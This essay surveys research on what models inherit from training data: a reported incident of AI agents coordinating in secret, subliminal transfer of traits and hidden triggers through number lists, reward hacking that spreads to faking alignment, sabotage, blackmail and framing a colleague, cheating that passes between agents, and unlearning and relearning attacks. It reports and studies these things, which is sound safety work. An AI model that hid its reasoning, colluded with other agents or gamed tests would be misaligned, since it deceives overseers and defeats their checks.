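Some people worry that future models could learn from accounts of the Hugging Face incident. One proposal is to train them only on text written before May 2026, because the earliest published examples of agents secretly coordinating date from that month. Later text describes how the agents found each other, which channels worked, how OpenAI caught them and how people reacted. It also includes samples of the agents' reasoning, from which a model could learn that people read such reasoning and that hiding it might be useful.

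The material is mostly lawful journalism and research, so the only objection is to what models might learn from it. The agents in the incident worked out how to coordinate without reading about it, and OpenAI's evidence suggests that reinforcement learning was the more important cause. Models could also learn about cheating from older writing, since researchers have discussed reward hacking for at least a decade. A cutoff date for training data would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

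It would also be very expensive. A model trained only on older text would lack information about later medicines, laws and software. Developers could let it search the web for recent facts, but those searches could also turn up reports of the incident. This knowledge is also useful for defense. OpenAI expects human attackers to adopt groups of cooperating agents, and a model trained without information about such an attack may be worse at stopping one.

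A narrower filter is more sensible. Developers could keep ordinary reporting about the incident but leave out the agents' messages, detailed coordination methods and long extracts from their reasoning. They could also add examples of agents that report an attack or refuse to join it. These changes would lose very little useful knowledge, so they may be worth making even if the risk is small.

The case for a complete cutoff depends on the prediction that training on text about the incident makes models behave worse. Developers could test this by training two copies of a small model on the same data, except that only one copy's data would include text about the incident, and comparing how often each hides its reasoning or coordinates with other agents without permission. A small model might not be capable enough to make use of that text, so finding no difference would be weak evidence about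 larger models. But if the copy trained on the text did behave worse, developers could repeat the experiment with the narrower filter before giving up everything written since April.

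## Experiments on what a model inherits from cheating or a bad teacher

A developer can filter a badly behaved model's outputs until they look harmless, train a second model on them, and still pass on the bad behaviour. Experiments have shown this mainly when both models started from the same base model. Other experiments show that a model rewarded for cheating on some coding tasks cheats more on others, but the results are mixed on whether the model also becomes deceptive or malicious.

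### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal more often, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

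*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the result in Qwen and Gemma, open-weight models from Alibaba and Google. Each student trained on 10,000 number lists, and a comparison student trained on lists from a copy of the model with no stated preference. The effect was larger for politicians than for animals. After training on lists from a teacher told to love Trump, Qwen named Trump in about 78 per cent of its answers, against about 0.06 per cent for the comparison student. But lists from a teacher that loved dogs, elephants or tigers made Qwen less likely to name that animal, and Ministral, from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect.

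Because a love of owls is harmless, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested a teacher that cheated at chess. The teacher played a program so strong that the only way to win was to tamper with the game, for example by overwriting the board, and it tried to do so every time. Three students then trained on 100,000 lists of numbers that the teacher had written. On average they tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for students whose teachers had not been altered to cheat. Each student played only 64 games, but even the least affected one tried to cheat in half of them.

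These students were trained on both the numbers and the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 most likely next tokens. A developer has these probabilities for its own models, but a customer of a hosted model usually doesn't. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained with its probabilities on 90,000 number lists answered 23.5 per cent of such prompts in French. A student trained only on the numbers never exceeded 17 per cent, even with 4.5 million lists. None of the students answered in French when the prompt had a man's name or no name.

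### Why the starting model matters

A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its number lists depend on a + b, and its liking for owls depends on b alone. Training the teacher to love owls raises b by 0.1, which also raises a + b by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights must then raise a + b by 0.1 to match the teacher's lists. Its training adjusts both weights equally, so b rises by 0.05 and the student's liking for owls rises half as much as the teacher's.

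If the student is a different model, its number lists might depend on a − b instead. Training would then raise a by 0.05 and lower b by 0.05, which would weaken the student's preference for owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the table of slopes that records how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs shift by Jd. If training reduces the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, with a step size of η, the student's first change in weights is

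s = ηJᵀJd, so that d · s = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The product d · s is positive when the two changes point in broadly the same direction. Here it is a step size times a squared length, so it can't be negative, whatever text the student trains on. It is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't affect the outputs the student copies. The derivation uses the same table J for both models, so both must start from the same weights.

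*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only a step taken near the shared starting point, whereas real distillation takes many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) therefore followed a whole training run in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher has extra outputs that play no part in recognising digits, and the student learns to copy only those. In the standard version, described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), the student trains on random noise and never sees a digit or a label. The students still recognised 55 per cent of digits on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, although single runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent. About 78 per cent of the training steps pointed towards better digit recognition, but only very slightly, so a weak effect in one direction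 can add up over many steps.

Results from language models mostly fit the theory. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student from the same base model improved from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent, while a comparison student stayed at 26.6. A student built on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5 per cent and its comparison student 9.3, though direct training on letter counting could raise Nemotron's score to 80.9. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), training on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats led a Qwen student to name cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and a Llama student to do so in a few per cent.

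A student does not strictly need to share a starting point with its teacher to pick up the teacher's preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared small models that differed in their starting weights, pretraining data, size or design. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, by a median of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19 per cent did, by a median of less than one point. The strongest results across different models often came after so much training that the student's general command of language had suffered.

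The gap narrowed when students learned from the teacher's full probabilities on text the students had written themselves. A preference for bears then passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But much of this transfer was hardly hidden, because the probabilities included those for words such as "bear". When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the calculation for one pair of different models, almost none of the effect remained.

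Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights and leaves the originals unchanged. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually faded when the standing instructions at testing differed from those in training. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also found it only with LoRA-style training. They trace it to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The student learns to reproduce this direction, which has different effects in different models. Tang and colleagues did get the effect while training all the weights of a small model, so it isn't purely a product of LoRA. But nobody has shown how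 strong it is in a commercial distillation run.

A hidden trait is therefore unlikely to have passed strongly from Claude to the models of the Chinese laboratories accused of distilling it, if those models have a different base. Visible habits can still pass, since any student can imitate a shortcut that appears in the worked solutions it trains on. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences crossed between model families through filtered prose. The risk of hidden inheritance is greatest when a developer trains a new model on the outputs of one of its own older models from the same base. The developer could reduce that risk by choosing a teacher from a different family, which is more dependable than scrambling the data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling or paraphrasing destroyed the signal in earlier work, but Tang and colleagues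 kept 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in one family of small models when they preserved only how often each number appeared.

### Whether cheating on code leads to worse behaviour

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied models that were rewarded for cheating. The researchers taught models how to cheat on coding tests, through either instructions or invented documents, and then ran reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where the cheats worked. Once the models had learned to cheat, they also pretended to share their developer's aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. The invented documents alone had not caused this behavior.

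Outsiders cannot rerun the experiment because Claude's weights and Anthropic's training tasks are private. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an open version built with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. It used 103 coding problems with wrong answers in the tests, so an honest solution failed. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. Models that learned to do this behaved worse in unrelated evaluations, including one in which they could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. Models trained on a version of the tasks without the loopholes did not get worse in this way.

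The UK AI Security Institute got a more mixed result with four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that all four learned to cheat when the instructions described the cheats, but that wider misbehaviour varied from model to model. GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed, while one Olmo model misbehaved in 12.8 per cent of cases, averaged over six tests. A single test accounts for 10.8 of those 12.8 points. In that test, an AI trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules, and the model did so 65 per cent of the time.

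Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found no such spread. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes and let the models find the cheats themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one set of tasks it replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Both models then cheated more on coding tasks they had never seen. Yet they almost never misbehaved on Anthropic's six tests for wider misbehaviour, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before this training.

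Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a new character. Both models were capable of broader misbehaviour, since they showed it after fine-tuning on written examples of bad behaviour. Another possible explanation for the null result is that, unlike Anthropic's models in some runs, theirs had not first been trained on documents about reward hacking. Such documents may teach a model to treat many separate tricks as one kind of wrongdoing. There may be more null results than the literature shows, since one reader replied that several earlier attempts had failed and gone unpublished.

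The experiments therefore support OpenAI's concern that rewarded cheating leads to more cheating. They give much weaker reason to expect a model that has cheated on code to also lie to its users or betray its developer. A buyer should test for both, but expect to find more cheating more often than lying or betrayal.

### Permission to cheat

Anthropic largely prevented the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that the cheat was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat. Preventing the cheating and adding varied safety training also helped.

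In Jose and Stastny's replication, one version of the permission read, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with such permission cheated, but their scores for wider misbehaviour were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. A likely reason is that training makes a rewarded action more probable in the circumstances where the model took it. A model that cheats with permission has practised doing what it was told, whereas one that cheats without permission has practised breaking a rule, which may generalise.

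Giving the permission in advance did not reduce misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny first trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, and it defended the practice in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance of all four runs scoring above all five others would be 1 in 126. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's stated opinion of cheating to predict how training on cheats will affect it.

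Evidence for permission as a remedy is also incomplete. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their models, although they agreed in the discussion of their post that low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars made the result hard to interpret. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* suggests that more complex traits may need detailed permission, which is a problem if a developer doesn't yet know what will go wrong. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can leave bad behaviour in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it.

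A developer can allow a model to exploit the developer's own faulty test, and then the model has broken no rule. But the developer can't give permission on behalf of a company whose servers the model breaks into or an author whose book it copies. Telling the model that such an act was allowed might keep it better behaved, but the company or author would have the same complaint as before.

### Removing the cheating answers

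*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) shows how the obvious alternative, deleting the examples in which a model cheated, can fail. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one wrong test and instructed it to pass the tests even if that meant writing special code for them. It cheated 28 per cent of the time. They then kept only honest solutions, checked many of them by hand, and fine-tuned the same model on the 146 that remained.

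The effect depended on the instructions the model saw during this training. When the instructions still encouraged cheating, the model learned to resist them and cheated less. When the researchers left those instructions out, the model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind, even though it had trained only on honest answers.

The written reasoning in the examples may explain this. It mentioned the tests in half of the examples, stated an aim to pass them in about a third, and identified one as wrong in a fifth. Without the instructions, the model was learning to think about the tests without being told to. Hidden traits like those that pass through number lists may have contributed, but they can't explain the whole effect. The same examples also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the examples, but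 every model tested cheated more than it did after training with the instructions included.

This was a small experiment on one kind of task, and the researchers doubt that the same process explains cheating in today's leading models. They also did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would have shown whether the honest code contributed to the effect. Still, a developer that discovers cheating in its training data should remove the reasoning that led to the cheating as well as the answers, or start again with examples from a model that nobody encouraged to cheat.

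### Cheating that spreads without training

An agent can also pick up cheating from what it reads while working. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. The models' weights never changed, so the results concern what agents see, not how developers train them. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test and a rule against bypassing the test. The agent could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat.

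Agents that worked alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. Just one added sentence, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty.

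Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record cheated too. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the test. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the system accepted the cheat. Among agents who were warned, 20 per cent cheated when the record did not label the cheat, and 82 per cent cheated when the record labelled it "accepted".

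The effect varied greatly between models. It appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested, and most of the experiments used one of these, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when shown a cheat that had been accepted. All the tasks involved code with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

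Seeing an accepted cheat made agents more likely to cheat even when the record was empty, but the effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In such cases, it makes more sense to clean the shared record and start again with fresh agents than to retrain or delete the model. Some of what the agents did at Hugging Face may likewise have come from reading one another's messages and not from their training. But if a developer later trains on the records of such a team, the cheating could enter the weights, and Vaid leaves open whether it would last.

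### Tests of a model's ancestry

A hidden trait matters only to someone who knows where a model came from, and the developer may not disclose this. Outsiders have two main ways to find out.

**Watermarks.** The provider of the teacher model can mark its answers with a secret rule. In a common design, the rule divides the possible next tokens into two equal groups at each step, "green" and "red", and the model slightly favours green. Readers notice nothing, but a student trained on enough of this text may come to favour green tokens too. Anyone with the secret rule can then count the green tokens in the student's own writing. For n tokens, the test score is

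z = (green tokens − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

If the student has learned to choose green tokens 51 per cent of the time, about 45,000 tokens will typically give a score of 4.3. A student that had never seen the marked text would score that high about once in 100,000 tests, provided the tokens can be treated as independent. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reached about this level of confidence with a student whose weights were public, when only 5 per cent of its fine-tuning text was watermarked.

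A watermark can't settle a dispute about older answers, because the provider has to add it before the copying starts. A distiller can also weaken the watermark by paraphrasing the answers. Even clear detection of the watermark shows only that the student trained on marked text, which could have come from ordinary web pages, as DeepSeek said of its base model. The provider would still need account records or similar evidence to show that the distiller deceived anyone.

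**Comparisons of behaviour.** An investigator gives two models the same prompts and checks whether they choose the same next words more often than unrelated models do. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena tested this method on more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). It identified 80 to 90 per cent of the models built from another model's weights, and 5 to 10 per cent of the matches it reported were wrong. Distillation is harder to detect this way, because the student has its own weights and may have learned from several teachers.

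How much such a result proves depends on why the investigator suspected the model. Suppose a test identifies 85 per cent of derived models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If an investigator screens 1,000 models, of which 20 are derived, the test will correctly flag 17 and wrongly flag 49, so about a quarter of the flagged models will be derived. If account records already indicate a 50 per cent chance that a particular model is derived, a positive result raises the probability to 94 per cent. That would be enough for a civil court, which usually requires a claim to be more likely true than not. A positive result from a broad search would justify asking for the training records but wouldn't prove the case.

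Subliminal learning might provide a third test. A provider could give its model an odd habit, such as the switch to French, and look for it in suspected students. An unrelated model is unlikely to acquire such a habit by chance, so its presence would be strong evidence that the suspect learned from the provider's model. Its absence would prove little, especially if the student had a different base. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to read an inherited trait from the changes that fine-tuning made to a student's weights. The method requires the weights of both the student and its base model, which an outsider has only if they are public or a court orders their release.

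Inspecting the training data may reveal less than examining the model. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists generated by a teacher with a preference from ordinary lists. Given one of each, it would tell them apart correctly 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. A court-appointed expert who read such lists would probably find nothing wrong with them.

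Under Mukherjee and Chang's proposed copyright rule, a positive result could help an author make an initial case that one model derives from another. But it could not show that the teacher's outputs were a material part of the student's training data, because none of these tests measures how much the student learned from those outputs.

### Which origins change behaviour

A developer's failure to pay for a licence is no reason to expect its model to be less safe, since paying for the same text would have produced the same weights. Likewise, a model trained on medical records may reveal them, and it is just as likely to do so if the patients consented, although their consent would have made the disclosure lawful.

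Rewarded cheating is different, because correcting it would change the rewards and therefore the weights. It is a good reason to expect more cheating on similar tasks, and a weaker reason to look for other kinds of misconduct. What a student inherits from its teacher depends on how the teacher behaves, how close the two models are, and whether the student sees the teacher's probabilities. Breaching the provider's terms doesn't change any of these, so a company that distils a cheating model with permission runs the same risk as one that uses false accounts.

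An unpaid licence could still be a warning sign. A developer that ignores copyright may also neglect safety testing, and its models would then behave worse on average, though the piracy wouldn't be the cause. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens. A customer worried about it would do better to ask for the developer's safety tests, which would reveal the problem directly, than for proof that it paid for books.

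## Experiments on removing what a model has learned

Retraining a large language model without its tainted data means paying for pretraining again, so researchers have developed unlearning to get the same result more cheaply. So far, unlearning works reliably only if the developer prepared for it before training or the tainted data was added late in training. The methods developers can apply to a finished model mostly hide what it has learned, and a little further training often brings the knowledge back.

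### Exact and approximate unlearning

Training depends partly on chance, because the software starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Two runs on the same data produce different models, so nobody can say exactly which model a developer would have had without a particular record. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines unlearning as exact if training on a record and then unlearning it gives the same probability distribution over models as never training on it.

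Retraining from scratch is the standard because it meets this definition automatically. A record that never enters the training run cannot affect the weights, and a judge can understand why without any mathematics.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. Let U be the unlearned model, R a model retrained without the data, and T any set of models that share some feature. Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, set out a common form of the condition:

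P(U in T) ≤ e^ε × P(R in T) + δ

P(R in T) ≤ e^ε × P(U in T) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the closer the match, and if both are zero the unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, a feature that 10 per cent of retrained models would have must appear in about 9 to 11 per cent of unlearned ones. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) requires only the first line, which limits how strongly any feature of the model can count as evidence that the developer did not retrain it.

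Large networks rarely come with such guarantees. Brimhall and colleagues tested whether an observer could tell an image classifier that had unlearned certain pictures from one retrained without them. They tried four published unlearning methods, and the observer could tell the difference in every case, even when the method had a mathematical certificate. The certificate permits a small difference, so this result does not refute it, but an owner who was promised a model just like a retrained one could fairly complain.

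Even perfect removal of data may leave an ability in place if other data teach it too. A model retrained without pirated novels will still write well, because it will have learned from the novels the developer bought. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures are people's own photographs from places such as Disney World.

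Retraining therefore satisfies an author who objects to the use of a book, but it may not satisfy a regulator who wants an ability gone. The regulator would have to decide which other data to remove, and how much, which is hard. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course, yet few people would want a model with no knowledge of chemistry.

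### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues made exact unlearning cheaper with a method called SISA, which stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works like this:

1. The developer splits the data into separate parts, called shards, and puts each record in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models exchange no information.
3. It feeds each shard to its model in slices, and saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice.
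4. When a user asks something, all the models answer and the system returns the most common answer.
5. To delete a record, the developer goes back to the last checkpoint from before that record's slice and retrains that one model from there.

If a developer splits a million records into 20 equal shards, deleting one record means retraining one model on the other 49,999 in its shard, which is about 5 per cent of the work of retraining from scratch. The saved checkpoints reduce that retraining by up to a third on average.

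The saving disappears quickly when the deletions are scattered. Each deletion misses a given shard with probability 19/20, so the chance that 100 random deletions all miss it is (19/20)^100, or about 0.006. Across 20 shards, that leaves about 0.1 shards untouched on average. For N records, S shards and K deletions handled together, the expected number of records to retrain on is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

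This gives about 401,000 records for 10 deletions and 994,000 for 100. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time at about three deletions per shard, or about 60 deletions in this example. But if all 100 records were in the same shard, the developer would have to retrain only one model.

It therefore helps to keep data from a doubtful source together. Achille, Kearns and colleagues call this compartmentalisation in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), and note that a developer can then drop a whole source with almost no computation. In tests on seven image classification tasks, such designs cut the computation needed to remove a sample to as little as 0.3 per cent of that for full retraining, though the models made more mistakes. A model trained on a single source also tends to be narrow and biased. If the tainted data are in every shard, the developer has to retrain everything.

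The main drawback of sharding is lower accuracy. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as with full retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs with 1,000 categories, they handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. The loss was much smaller when every model started from one already trained on public data, but that only helps if the public data are clean.

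Gupta and colleagues showed that the guarantee can also fail when people decide what to delete after seeing what the models reveal. If everyone whose records sit in one shard asked for deletion, SISA would end up with 19 full shards and an empty one, which a fresh random split of the remaining records would almost never produce. In their experiments, adding a little noise to the published answers defeated this kind of attack.

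Sharding is of little use to developers of large language models, because a model trained on a twentieth of the data would be much weaker and every question would have to go to 20 models. Bogen and colleagues note that a finished model such as Llama 3 also cannot be converted to sharding. Checkpoints are more useful, because developers save them anyway. Suppose pretraining cost $100 million and fine-tuning $2 million. If a rival's answers entered only during fine-tuning, the developer can remove them exactly by returning to the base model and repeating the fine-tuning without them, for $2 million. Removing a pirated book used from the start of pretraining would cost $102 million. The cost of removal can therefore depend much more on when the tainted data entered training than on how much of it there was.

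### Unlearning in a finished language model

To unlearn after training, a developer usually collects a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set of things it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the ordinary training rule:

new weight = old weight + step size × slope of the error

Each step raises the model's error on the text to be forgotten, which makes that text less probable. Because the error has no upper limit, the method keeps raising it long after the text has become unlikely, and this can ruin the model. A common variant therefore also trains the model on the retain set in the usual way.

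Negative preference optimisation (NPO) deals with the problem by easing off. Let r be the current probability of a forgotten answer divided by its probability before unlearning. In the simplest setting, the method multiplies each gradient ascent step by

2r ÷ (1 + r)

At the start r is 1, so the step has its full size. When the answer has become a hundred times less likely, the step is about 2 per cent of that size.

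Another group of methods changes the model's internal activity. In certain layers, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activity produced by forget-set text in a random direction, so the model processes the unwanted subject as a kind of noise. It keeps the activity for other text close to what it was.

Researchers mostly compare these methods on three benchmarks from 2024, including TOFU and MUSE. In TOFU, a model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. Because the authors are invented, it is easy to train a comparison model without any information about them. None of the methods tested in the TOFU paper worked well. MUSE uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, and checks for copied passages, remembered facts, traces that reveal what was in the training data, and damage to the rest of the model. Most of the eight methods tested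 in the MUSE paper suppressed the text to some degree, but only one avoided serious leaks about what the model had trained on.

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In the original study, RMU reduced one model's score on the biology questions from about 64 to 31 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, with little loss of general knowledge. But the questions are an imperfect measure. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent.

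Scores have since risen a great deal. *BLADE* (2026) reports a test in which a model had to forget 1 per cent of the TOFU authors. The new method scored 0.970 and NPO 0.640 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting with the quality of other answers. Nearly all the difference came from leaks about the forgotten authors, which an AI judge rated at 0.01 out of 2 for the new method and 1.23 for NPO. Anyone who only asked questions of the model treated with the new method would think it had forgotten those authors.

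### How the knowledge comes back

Researchers usually test this with a relearning attack, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model and see what returns. BLADE itself performed worse under such an attack. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found that relearning was much more effective than attacks that only change the wording of the prompt. Some attacks do not change the weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how Łucki and colleagues edited an unlearned model's internal activity while it ran, which raised its score on the WMDP biology questions to 64.7 per cent, compared with 64.4 per cent before unlearning.

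Customers can also undo unlearning by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method related to RMU, and found that fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made it ineffective. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might restore the knowledge without realizing anyone had tried to remove it.

Compression can have the same effect. To save memory, companies often round a model's weights to fewer possible values. Suppose unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. If the compressed model stores only tenths, both values become 0.5 and the change is lost. Unlearning methods that try to protect the rest of the model make similarly small changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models unlearned with such methods retained an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision, and 83 per cent after compression to four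 bits per weight.

Relearning attacks would prove little about a novel if they required the whole text, since the attacker would already have a copy. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether part of the forgotten material is enough. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and asked about others that nobody could have worked out from them. The models regained 88 per cent of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

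The result depends heavily on the choice of attack. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared fine-tuning on the retain set, on the forget set and on both. Fine-tuning on both recovered the most forgotten content, whichever unlearning method had been used. Some models looked safe after fine-tuning on the retain set alone, but most of the forgotten content came back once the attacker also had forgotten examples. A regulator should therefore not let the developer choose the test.

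Newer methods make removed knowledge harder to recover, but they don't guarantee that it is gone. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a method that changes minor components of the model's internal activity. Models treated with it scored lower on biology and cyber questions after an attack. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports less recovery on all three benchmarks, and its models also learned new tasks more easily after treatment.

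### Distilling the unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves as if it never learned something has actually forgotten it. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and a clean one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the clean model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both languages. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the clean one learned it. A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the clean one.

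The knowledge had stayed in the old weights without showing in the outputs, so a student model trained on those outputs did not receive it. This fits the finding that hidden traits pass mainly between models with the same starting weights. It also suggests a remedy of unlearning first and then distilling the result into a fresh model. Distilled models resisted relearning much better than models that had only undergone unlearning, and some came close to the clean model.

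Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random numbers

β sets the size of the random numbers. If α is 0, the copy is undamaged, and if α and β are both 1, nothing of the old model is left. The student then learns from the undamaged model until it has regained most of its useful abilities. The greater the damage, the better the student resisted relearning and the longer it took to repair.

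At the strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, which helps a developer that cannot find every tainted passage. But these were small models trained to do simple tasks. With Gemma 2 2B, a Google model, the method again made relearning harder, but the model scored 4.88 per cent lower on a test of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled it for too short a time. If a model cost $100 million to train, the method would cost $60 million to $80 million, which is not much of a saving over retraining unless the developer already planned to distil the model for other reasons, as many do.

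Distillation may remove an ability without removing the legal taint. The student model is still derived from the tainted one, so it could fall under the copyright rule that Mukherjee and Chang propose.

Achille and colleagues describe a similar idea, a "clean room". A model trained on protected pictures generates new ones that are as different from the originals as possible, and a second model trains only on the new pictures. This would look to Mukherjee and Chang like the laundering they want to stop. It also works badly for now. In one test, a flower classifier trained on the generated pictures was right 52 per cent of the time, against 96 per cent for one trained on the originals.

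### Filtering data before training

A model cannot quickly relearn a subject it never learned, so another approach is to filter that subject out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological weapons. A first filter looked for suspicious terms and let about nine documents in ten through. A small language model could then read the rest and decide which were about biological weapons. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

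The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on the dangerous ones. They resisted learning the dangerous material through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects.

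Filtered models could still use information in their prompts. They answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, so a filtered model with a search tool could look up what it had never learned. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. The researchers also tried training models on deliberately false documents about the subject, but this often increased the models' scores.

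This kind of filter identifies text by subject, so it cannot distinguish a pirated novel from a bought one. To do that, the developer needs records of where each file came from. Filtering the data also does not change a model that has already been trained on it.

Differential privacy is another precaution. The developer adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model, which leaves little to remove if one person complains. Achille and colleagues warn that the protection weakens as the group of records grows, so it would be of little use for a library of seven million pirated books. More noise also makes the model worse.

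### What unlearning can do for the law

The UK's data protection regulator wrote in draft guidance in 2020 that erasing a person's data might be impossible without retraining the model or "deleting the model altogether", as Gupta and colleagues note. Unlearning is attractive because it seems to offer an alternative to both. Bogen and colleagues, who are computer scientists and lawyers, argue that it often cannot do what the law requires, because people use the word for two different things. One is removal, which takes the influence of certain data out of the weights, and the other is suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely.

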